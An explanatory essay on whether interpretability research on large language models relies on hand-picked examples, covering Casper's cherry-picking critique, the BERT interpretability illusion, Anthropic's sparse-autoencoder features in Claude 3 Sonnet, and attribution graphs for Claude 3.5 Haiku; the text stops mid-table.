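# Whether interpretability research on large language models still relies on hand-picked examples

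## The charge of cherry-picking and the terms needed to judge it

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI systems. Engineers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes them step by step until the network does its task well. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next word. Its builders do not write its rules by hand, and they cannot tell from the weights why it gives one answer and not another. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared this to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can raise a plant by watering and weeding without knowing how it works.

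Some researchers study models from the outside, by varying the prompt and recording the answers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal activity instead, and their best-known results are worked examples, such as a part of a network that detects curves or one that picks the right name to finish a sentence. Critics suspected that researchers chose to publish the examples that had come out well, and complained that most of them came from small models doing easy tasks. From 2024, AI companies applied similar methods to the large models they sell. Since then, the dispute has been over whether this work answered the critics or had the same problem in larger models.

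### Features, circuits and interventions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which depends on the activations in earlier layers and on the weights in between. The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector x. If the layer has 768 neurons, x is a point in 768-dimensional space.

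The simplest way to interpret a layer is to take its neurons one at a time and look for the inputs that activate each one most. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this for InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle, but also a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call a mixed neuron like this polysemantic. They attribute it to what they call superposition, in which the network saves space by spreading one concept over several neurons that mainly do something else. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

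For this reason, researchers usually look for directions rather than single neurons. A feature is a direction that a method has isolated in a model's internal activity, and it often matches a concept people can name. In the simplest case, its strength on a given input is the dot product v·x, where v is the direction and x is the model's internal activity on that input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds such directions by learning to rewrite x as a sum of a few features from a very long list. In a common version, the SAE computes a strength for every feature, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and then rebuilds the activity as x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to make |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ small, with the length of each dᵢ held fixed. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises the use of many features at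 once, and λ sets the balance. Training uses no concept labels, and people name the features afterwards. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found further curve detectors, which filled gaps left by the study of single neurons. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the curve circuit described by Olah and colleagues, a curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation in an earlier layer, arranged along the arc. It receives negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. One can read the weights as a small algorithm that looks for short pieces of curve that line up.

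Such a reading is still a hypothesis, which researchers can test with an intervention, turning a feature up or down inside the running model and observing what changes. If a neuron recognises dogs, silencing it should make the network worse at recognising dogs but no worse at recognising lorries. Interventions provide stronger evidence than a picture of what activates a neuron, though researchers dispute how to interpret some of them. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a method which alters activity within a chosen set of directions can create an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that this definition would also classify explanations most people accept as illusions, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues had found resulted from how they did their training and evaluation.

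### What Casper objected to

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, made the charge of cherry-picking in 2023, in a twelve-part series of essays that judged the field from an engineer's point of view. One of his main examples was *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues presented three circuits from InceptionV1. One circuit consists of curve detectors. Another has two mirrored pathways, for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to both. In the third, a neuron that detects cars, with windows above and wheels below, feeds a later layer where the car signal is spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs.

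Casper complained that a network of this size contains an enormous number of possible circuits. The first five layers of InceptionV1 alone have 1,056 neurons, which can form about 196 million groups of three, though most of these are uninteresting. Olah and colleagues picked a few groups whose connections appeared to make sense, did not correct for the number of hypotheses they could have tried, and told a story about how each one works.

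A researcher who tests one false hypothesis at the usual 5 percent threshold has a one in twenty chance of a spurious success. One who tests a hundred should expect about five, and if the researcher publishes only those five, readers see no failures. The standard correction in statistics is to tighten the threshold as the number of tests grows. Circuit research mostly has no such threshold, so the nearest equivalent would be a count of how many candidates the researchers examined and how many made sense. Casper added a reason to worry about spurious circuits in particular. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can make a network perform a task just by deleting the connections that do not help, so a subnetwork that performs the task may not be the mechanism the full network uses.

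Casper made a similar complaint about an earlier paper, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which used computer-generated images to show what a neuron responds to. The images at the top of the paper are easy to describe. Casper compared them with the output for a deep layer of another network, Inception-v4, which he found much murkier and, in his experience, more typical. The comparison gives his complaint some support, but it changes the network as well as the selection. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also published an appendix where readers can browse every unit in layers 3a to 5b. Readers can use it to check the selection, although it does not include a count of how many units are clear.

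Casper objected to papers that build their argument out of their best examples. He had no objection to showing such examples, and admitted to putting the rosiest ones in the first figure of his own papers. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) followed *Zoom In* with a detailed study of one family of neurons, the curve detectors, and Casper called the follow-up work thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. The remaining dispute was over how much one well-explained family of neurons shows about the method, given that detecting curves is a simple task and the network does it in much the way one would guess.

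Casper feared most that cherry-picking would steer the whole field toward methods that work well only on selected examples. Suppose that one method fully explains five circuits in a hundred and none of the other ninety-five, while another gives a rough but correct account of sixty. If a paper needs only three well-explained circuits, the first method looks better, and other researchers will adopt and refine it. Räuker, Ho, Casper and colleagues (2022) had already described this effect in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of the field. They expected it to favour methods that explain simple processes, because simple processes produce clear illustrations. For instance, a method that ties each concept to a single neuron can do well on selected neurons and still miss every concept that the network represents across many neurons.

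An engineer looking for a fault in a model cannot choose a convenient circuit to study, because the fault may lie in a complicated one. Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that interpretability is useful for safety mainly for finding bugs and guiding their repair, and on that view a method's average and worst-case performance matter far more than its best. Räuker and colleagues proposed testing methods on randomly chosen neurons and tasks, or on ones that an adversary has picked to be difficult, and stating openly when a method succeeds only in limited cases.

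Casper took some care to avoid cherry-picking in his own criticism of the field. To judge how well interpretability papers evaluate their methods, he reviewed all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles that were accepted at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI. He judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. The sample is very small and the judgements were his alone, but the selection rule at least prevented him from picking individual papers to criticise.

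Olah and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They called their main claims speculative and proposed treating interpretability as a natural science that begins with qualitative discoveries, like the first drawings of cells under a microscope. They also pointed out that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. This is a fair defence of each individual circuit, but it does not show how many other circuits would have passed the same test.

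### A warning from BERT

Two years before Casper's essays, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that an explanation can look convincing and still depend on which texts the researchers examined. The group, based at Google, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model published in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random portion of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron in the last layer, the group then listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

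For example, neuron 221's top sentences in the Quora collection were questions about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash among others. In the Wikipedia passages, they described events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket or case. A researcher with only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident answer, but the answer would have depended on which collection it was.

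Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether neuron 221 was unusual by having people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
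| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The second row shows that a direction drawn at random, which no method has picked out as meaningful, gave patterns as often as a real neuron did. Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of BERT's internal space. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, people are quick to see patterns. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions, and another recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions.

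The samples are small and the study covers one model, mostly its last layer, so the percentages do not carry over to SAE features in a modern language model. The group also did not conclude that BERT has no meaningful directions. For 1.9 percent of the neuron-word pairs it checked, a rate well above chance, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four text collections. Within any single collection, the figure was between 23 and 30 percent, so most of the apparent regularities did not hold across all four.

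### Four choices that can bias a result

The BERT study chose its neurons at random, but their top-activating sentences were still misleading. "Cherry-picking" therefore covers several different choices, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A researcher first chooses which feature to show. Casper criticized how *Zoom In* made this choice, and drawing features at random addresses that criticism. The researcher then chooses texts or images to illustrate the feature. Top examples from a single collection can suggest a meaning that a second collection contradicts, as with neuron 221, and they leave out the many inputs that activate the feature only weakly.

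The choice of prompt, or more broadly of task, is a separate matter. Casper's example was a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. They concluded that the model collects the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. Casper wrote a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. The rule would discard Bob and Charlie and answer "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The explanation may be entirely right for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but it does not show how the model identifies the recipient in general.

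Finally, researchers choose which parts of an explanation to draw. Olah and colleagues mention that their curve detectors have a long tail of smaller connections to other features, and that more direct pathways bypass the left and right branches of the dog-head circuit. They left these out of the main account. A diagram with every connection would be unreadable, but a reader who sees only the simplified one cannot tell whether the omitted connections account for a twentieth of the behaviour or half of it.

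### Existence, prevalence and the size of the model

How much harm these choices do depends on the claim. Suppose a shopkeeper finds a forged coin among 10,000 in the till. That coin is an existence proof that the till contains forgeries, even if the shopkeeper picked it out because it looked odd. A claim about how common forgeries are is a prevalence claim. To support one, the shopkeeper must draw coins at random, because coins picked for looking odd can't establish the share that are forged, however many are picked. If 3 out of 100 randomly drawn coins are forged, the share in the till is probably between 0.6 and 8.5 percent.

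*Zoom In* makes both existence and prevalence claims. One existence claim is that InceptionV1 has a circuit for detecting curves. Olah and colleagues supported it with seven separate lines of evidence, including a version of the circuit with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original. Such evidence matters even for a single example, because a long enough search with a weak test will always turn up something that looks like a circuit. They also made a prevalence claim when they wrote that thousands of hours of study had led them to believe "the typical case" is an understandable neuron or direction. This may well be true, but the essay gives no sample that readers could use to check it. They were more guarded about whether the same features recur across different networks, and called their evidence for this anecdotal.

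Studying large models seemed likely to settle at least part of the argument. Räuker and colleagues had written that methods that don't work on large models would have little direct practical value, and Casper had complained that researchers kept to toy problems whose solutions a person could guess beforehand. A clear result from a commercial language model would meet both objections, because people use such models and some of their behaviour is too complicated for anyone to write down the mechanism in advance. SAEs also made it possible to extract features in bulk, without an expert spending hours on each neuron.

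None of this changes how researchers choose which examples to print. If one feature in a thousand is clear enough to print, a dictionary of 1,000 features yields a single good illustration and a dictionary of ten million yields 10,000, more than any paper could hold. A bigger model can therefore make a method look far more successful even when the share of clear features is the same. In 2024, Casper renewed the charge of cherry-picking, this time against Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review written in part by researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned against relying on toy models and on selected subtasks of larger ones.

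## Chosen features from Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, researchers had trained SAEs mostly on small language models, and nobody outside the large AI companies could test whether the method worked on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their team's previous paper had studied a one-layer model. This time they trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Sonnet's internal activity halfway through its layers.

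About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). That left about 12 million live features, which would take one person about 23 years to read at one a minute without a break. Templeton and colleagues therefore searched for the features they wanted to see.

### How the team searched

"Scaling Monosemanticity" mainly found features by taking a prompt written about a concept and listing the features that activated most strongly on a chosen word. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The list also included, lower down, separate features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. A language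 model wrote short labels for the features, which made the lists quick to scan.

The strongest features on a prompt often relate to punctuation or grammar. To filter these out, the team kept only the features that were active on every prompt about the concept it was studying and inactive on every prompt in a contrasting set. Claude 3 models wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. When the team looked for features that respond to an image of the Golden Gate Bridge, it discarded any that also responded to an image of Taylor Swift, because some features activate on almost any picture.

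Once the researchers had found an interesting feature, they could look at its nearest neighbours, the features whose directions make the smallest angles with its own. Near the bridge feature they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, and one for Lake Tahoe farther away.

They also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one influences the next word. They pick two possible next words, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany", and compute the gradient g, which describes how a small change in the model's activity would change the gap between its scores for the two words. The attribution of feature i is aᵢ = fᵢ(g·dᵢ), the feature's strength multiplied by the effect of its direction on the gap. Switching the feature off would shrink the gap by roughly this amount. By this measure, a feature for harmful content contributed most to the word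 "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine.

These are sensible ways to search a very large collection, but a researcher who searches for a concept and publishes the feature that turns up has selected it because it matches the concept. Some features will match by accident. If each of the 12 million live features had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, about 120 would. A match on the search prompts is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents the concept, and stronger evidence has to come from texts and experiments that were not used to find it.

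Templeton and colleagues also do not say how often they looked for a concept and found no feature for it, except for a few families of concepts, such as chemical elements and London boroughs.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

"Scaling Monosemanticity" first presents four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose them because their meanings are straightforward, which makes automatic grading more reliable. They wrote that the four are "not intended to be a representative example of all features in our SAEs", and that they aimed here only to show that interpretable features exist. To support broader claims, they later compared randomly chosen features with randomly chosen neurons.

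The researchers tested each of the four features for specificity, meaning whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. For each feature, they took about 1,000 activations from the text used to train the SAE and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, grade each one against the feature's description. They checked some of the grades by hand.

| Grade | Relation between the description and the text |
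|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the activating words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Identifies the activating words cleanly |

Where the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active, the text is almost always about the bridge, and Claude 3 Opus gave it high grades. At weaker activations, the grades fall and the feature also responds to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature activates weakly even on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through.

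Templeton and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the decline. A weak activation may represent low confidence or a loose association. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or other features that are not quite at right angles may interfere. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

The reverse question, whether the feature activates whenever the concept is present, was harder to test. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls this sensitivity and reports a basic check using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. This is good evidence that the feature follows the concept across languages, since the SAE was not trained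 to match concepts across languages. But these sentences are about as clear a case of the concept as possible, so the check does not show how often the feature activates when the concept appears in ordinary text.

### What the feature does when it is weakly active

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is named for the text that activates it most strongly. Robert Aizi, who had also worked on SAEs, objected to this way of naming features in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), comparing it to calling water "the drowning liquid". He pointed out that in the median case where the feature is active, the text is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's grading. He estimated by eye from the published graph that under 10 percent of the activations fit the name.

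Aizi also thought the way Anthropic displayed examples hid the problem. The online feature browser divides a feature's activations, from zero to the maximum, into equal-width bands and samples examples at random from each. If 90 percent of the activations fall in the lowest band, readers still see plenty of the rare, clean examples at the top. Aizi asked Anthropic to show the share of activations in each band.

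Templeton and colleagues had already responded to this kind of objection. They expected very weak activations to mean little and argued that the largest ones have the most effect on what the model does. They had also found that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's copy of the model's activity much worse. A commenter on Aizi's post made a similar point and suggested weighting each activation by its size. For example, if a feature had 90 irrelevant activations of strength 1 and 10 relevant ones of strength 20, only 10 percent of its activations would fit its name, but those would make up 69 percent of the total strength (200 of 290).

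The same commenter granted that weak activations matter somewhat, because removing them worsens the model's predictions, and that they complicate the study of circuits. If a later feature depends on a weak activation of the bridge feature, knowing what the strong activations mean does not explain that dependence.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how the feature is used. A researcher who wants to push the model toward a concept can set the feature to a high value, where its meaning is clear. An engineer who wants an alarm for coding errors has to choose how active the corresponding feature must be to trigger it. As Aizi noted, a low threshold produces many false alarms and a high one misses real errors. Aizi also asked what fraction of tokens have any feature active at more than half its maximum. If the fraction is small, strong activations account for only a small part of what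 the model is doing, however well they fit their names. The evidence for the bridge feature does not include this figure, so Aizi's objection still limits what the name covers, though it does not refute the claim that the feature exists.

### Turning features up

Templeton and colleagues also tested features by steering the model with them. They fixed a feature's strength at a chosen value k, left the rest of the middle layer's activity x unchanged, and let the remaining layers run. The new activity is x′ = x + (k − fᵢ)dᵢ, and they applied the change at every token.

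Setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the transit feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature amplified.

The search did not guarantee either result. The researchers named the features by looking at texts that activate them, then steered the model in conversations where the features were inactive. If a direction merely happened to line up with texts about the bridge, there would be no particular reason to expect steering with it to make the model talk about the bridge.

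The strength of the intervention makes the results of steering harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required values outside the range the feature reaches on its own. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while they changed only one. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum, and the value that worked differed from feature to feature. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model broke down and might repeat one token endlessly. Steering therefore shows what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the feature does at ordinary strengths. Templeton and colleagues also do not report how many features they failed to steer. Researchers at Anthropic have since studied which features can steer the model. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features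 Will Steer Model Behavior*, a short research note from 2026 by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, relates this ability to a feature's connections further on in the network.

The paper's most careful treatment of a single chosen feature concerns errors in code. While looking for features that respond to programming, the team noticed one that activated on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. They then tested other explanations for what it detected. The feature activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not activate on "rihgt" in an ordinary English sentence, so it was not a general detector of misspellings. It also activated on division by zero and invalid inputs, so it responded to other errors in code as well.

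Setting the feature to three times its maximum on a correct program made the model produce a false error message. Setting it to minus five times its maximum on a faulty program made the model give the output that the program would have produced without the bug. When the researchers added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program correctly, though they warned that this effect depends on the details of the prompt. The examples are still hand-picked, but several could have contradicted the proposed meaning, and one narrowed it.

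### From Kobe Bryant to Sacramento

Templeton and colleagues also used features to follow the model's intermediate steps. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, the capital of California. A person would think of the team or the city, then the state, then its capital.

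The researchers compared the correct answer with Albany, the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals. They then ablated each active feature (set it to zero) and measured the change in the gap between the correct answer and Albany. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Ranking by attribution gave the same five in a slightly different order.

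A researcher who looked only at the most active features would have missed much of this. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity across the prompt, and the California feature ranked 97th. Across this prompt and another, about a man called John who wants to be alone and so is probably sad, a feature's attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect of ablating it, compared with 0.12 for its activity.

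The five features could be appearing whenever Bryant is mentioned, regardless of the question. To check, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, expecting an answer that begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivals and competitors, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This is expected if the model uses the state to find the capital but does not need it to find the rival.

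Templeton and colleagues then called the Sacramento prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example." They reported that with other comparison words, the method sometimes picked out features connected broadly with trivia questions or places. The comparison word matters because attribution measures the difference between a feature's effects on the two words. A feature that raises both words' scores equally gets zero attribution, so changing the comparison word changes which features cancel out. The researchers suspect that the broad features steer the model toward naming a city rather than just repeating the question.

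On some other prompts, the important features related mostly to the words of the input or to the answer itself, with no interesting steps between them. "Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests that in those cases the main computation happens before or after the middle layer, the only one its SAEs covered, and preliminary results from other layers supported this. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report how many prompts were tried or how many gave a clear chain. The example therefore shows that the model can go through recognisable intermediate concepts on its way to an answer, but not how often it does so or how often this method would reveal it.

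### Casper's ten predictions

To guard against judging the work by hindsight, Stephen Casper posted ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, each with a probability, on 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the paper was published. The prediction market site Manifold reprints the full list on its page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. On the day the paper came out, Casper (2024) graded the predictions in *EIS XIII*, a sequel to the earlier series of essays.

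| Prediction | Probability | Met, according to Casper |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| "Streetlight edits": choose features that look interpretable, then turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A cherry-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and remove a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
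| Adapt a model by training adjustments to its SAE features, and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that a model loses unwanted abilities on unfamiliar inputs while its SAE is running | 20% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs from the SAE's errors | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
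| Make arbitrary edits that nobody chose by looking at features first | 5% | No |

For each prediction with probability p, Casper gave the paper 1 − p points if the prediction came true and −p if it did not. The three successes add 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures subtract 1, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper, though "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights", had underperformed expectations.

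The paper's score of three out of ten is close to what Casper predicted, which makes it less damning. Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74, which is the number of items the paper would be expected to meet on average. It met every item that Casper considered more likely than not and none of the others, which was the most likely outcome under the forecast. Which items the paper met is more informative than how many it met. All of them allow researchers to choose their examples, while most of the others require a method to succeed at a task that did not come from looking at the features.

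Casper called the work "streetlight demos", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If researchers first find a feature and then show a change in behaviour that it produces, almost any clear feature will yield a successful demonstration. Casper also complained that the headline finding, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", oversold the results, and that the paper did not mention the interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. This last complaint applies most directly to the lists of top-activating texts. The grades at lower activation strengths and the steering experiments provide evidence beyond the kind that misled a reader about neuron 221.

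Several commenters defended the paper. One argued that it was an important open question whether interpretability works on larger models, which might have been harder to interpret, or easier if fewer of their neurons had to represent several concepts. The commenter added that independent researchers could run many of the experiments Casper wanted, but only Anthropic had the model access needed for the scaling experiment. That is a good reason for Anthropic to have done this work first, but it does not explain how the team chose the features it displayed.

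Another commenter asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the steering experiments were good, and that he had marked the third prediction as met because of them, but that they did not show SAEs were competitive. He said an experiment should use SAEs to make a list of edits fixed beforehand, for example from a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on changing facts stored in language models, and compare the results with those of other methods for changing a model's behaviour. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a great deal of computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

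Templeton and colleagues included a small comparison in an appendix, using seven features that had steered the model successfully. For each, they built an alternative direction by subtracting the model's average activity on one or two examples without the concept from its average activity on one or two examples with it. The alternative worked about as well in two cases, gender bias and agreement, and failed to steer usefully in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. But because the SAE feature had already succeeded in all seven cases, the comparison could not reveal concepts for which only the alternative worked. A fair test would also include concepts for which SAE steering had failed. The researchers described their tuning of the alternative directions as unsystematic, and said that with more examples such methods might match or outperform features.

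Aizi made a demand much like Casper's, asking for "called-shot" features, which researchers name before they know whether the SAE has found them. As a rough test, Aizi took the 22 safety-related features that the paper lists from its smallest SAE and found counterparts for only 7 in the list from the largest. A commenter replied that neither list was exhaustive and bet, at 80 percent confidence, that a search of the full set would turn up at least some of the missing ones. The lists do include only what the team had found and chosen to print, so a feature missing from the list may be absent from the SAE, or the team may not have found or printed it.

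On Manifold, traders bet on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of Casper's ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" after its creator invited anyone who disagreed to make a case. The threshold was high, and Casper said that two of the ten items would not have counted as interpretability.

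## Chosen prompts: how attribution graphs are made and where researchers choose

The Sacramento example in Claude 3 Sonnet showed which features mattered to an answer but not how they were connected, and it covered only the middle layer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method that traces connections through all the layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains and tests the method, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model released in October 2024.

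For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which other features and which influenced the model's next word. Most of the process is automated, but researchers choose the prompt and make further choices at almost every later step.

### Replacing neurons with features

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token of the text, and each layer in turn adds to this vector. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and process each token's vector separately.

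An SAE describes the activity at one point in the model, but not the calculation that turns it into the activity at the next point. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which learns to predict what an MLP layer puts out from what goes into it. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer k, the two main equations are:

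aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k for one token. Each row of the encoder matrix Eₖ is the direction that one feature reads, so Eₖxₖ is a list with one number for each feature in the layer. JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The result is aₖ, the list of feature strengths. In the second equation, ŷₖ is the CLT's copy of yₖ, the real output of the MLP in layer k. The decoder matrix Dⱼₖ contains the directions that the features of layer j write into layer k. For example, the copy for layer 3 is the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3.

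Training minimises Σₖ|ŷₖ − yₖ|² + λΣᵢ tanh(c|dᵢ|aᵢ), where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is all of its decoder directions joined into one vector. As in an SAE, the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once. The difference is tanh, which levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strong feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. The constant c sets how soon it levels off.

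The CLT that Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its copy has a normalised error of 21.7 percent.

### From features to a graph

Errors in the copy can build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected version of the model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They replace the MLP layers with the CLT, then add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's output at every token and layer. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which can influence features, but researchers can't interpret them or trace what caused them.

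The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, at the values they had when the original model read the prompt. They do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its activity.

After these steps, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

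Freezing attention also means the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to attention patterns and published the work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their site for this research.

With attention frozen, one feature's direct influence on another is linear. The researchers define the edge from a source feature s to a target t as

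A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct paths between them, including paths through attention. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, the edge is 2. A target's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold, so in the local replacement model the edges fully account for each feature's activity. Besides features and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the most likely next tokens.

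Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The computer takes the absolute value of every edge, scales the edges coming into each node so that they add up to 1, and puts the results in a matrix M. It then computes

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. M covers direct connections, M² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose that Dallas features supply half of the input to Texas features, which in turn supply 0.4 of the input to the answer. That path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the Dallas features also supply 0.1 of the answer's input directly, their total influence is 0.3.

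By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. On a prompt about the made-up International Advanced Security Group, the default node threshold leaves 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 percent leaves 236 and one of 70 percent leaves 27.

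For the Haiku paper, Lindsey and colleagues added a step in which they tagged "key nodes of interest" so that pruning would not remove them. The published graphs therefore partly reflect what they had already decided was important.

### Grouping features by hand

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the state's capital, or has memorised the answer from a similar sentence. The prompt is a convenient first example because a person can easily name the intermediate step and check whether a feature for it appears.

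A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers looked at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, gave it a label, and merged related features into groups that they call supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, these included the following:

| Supernode | Some of the features in it |
|---|---|
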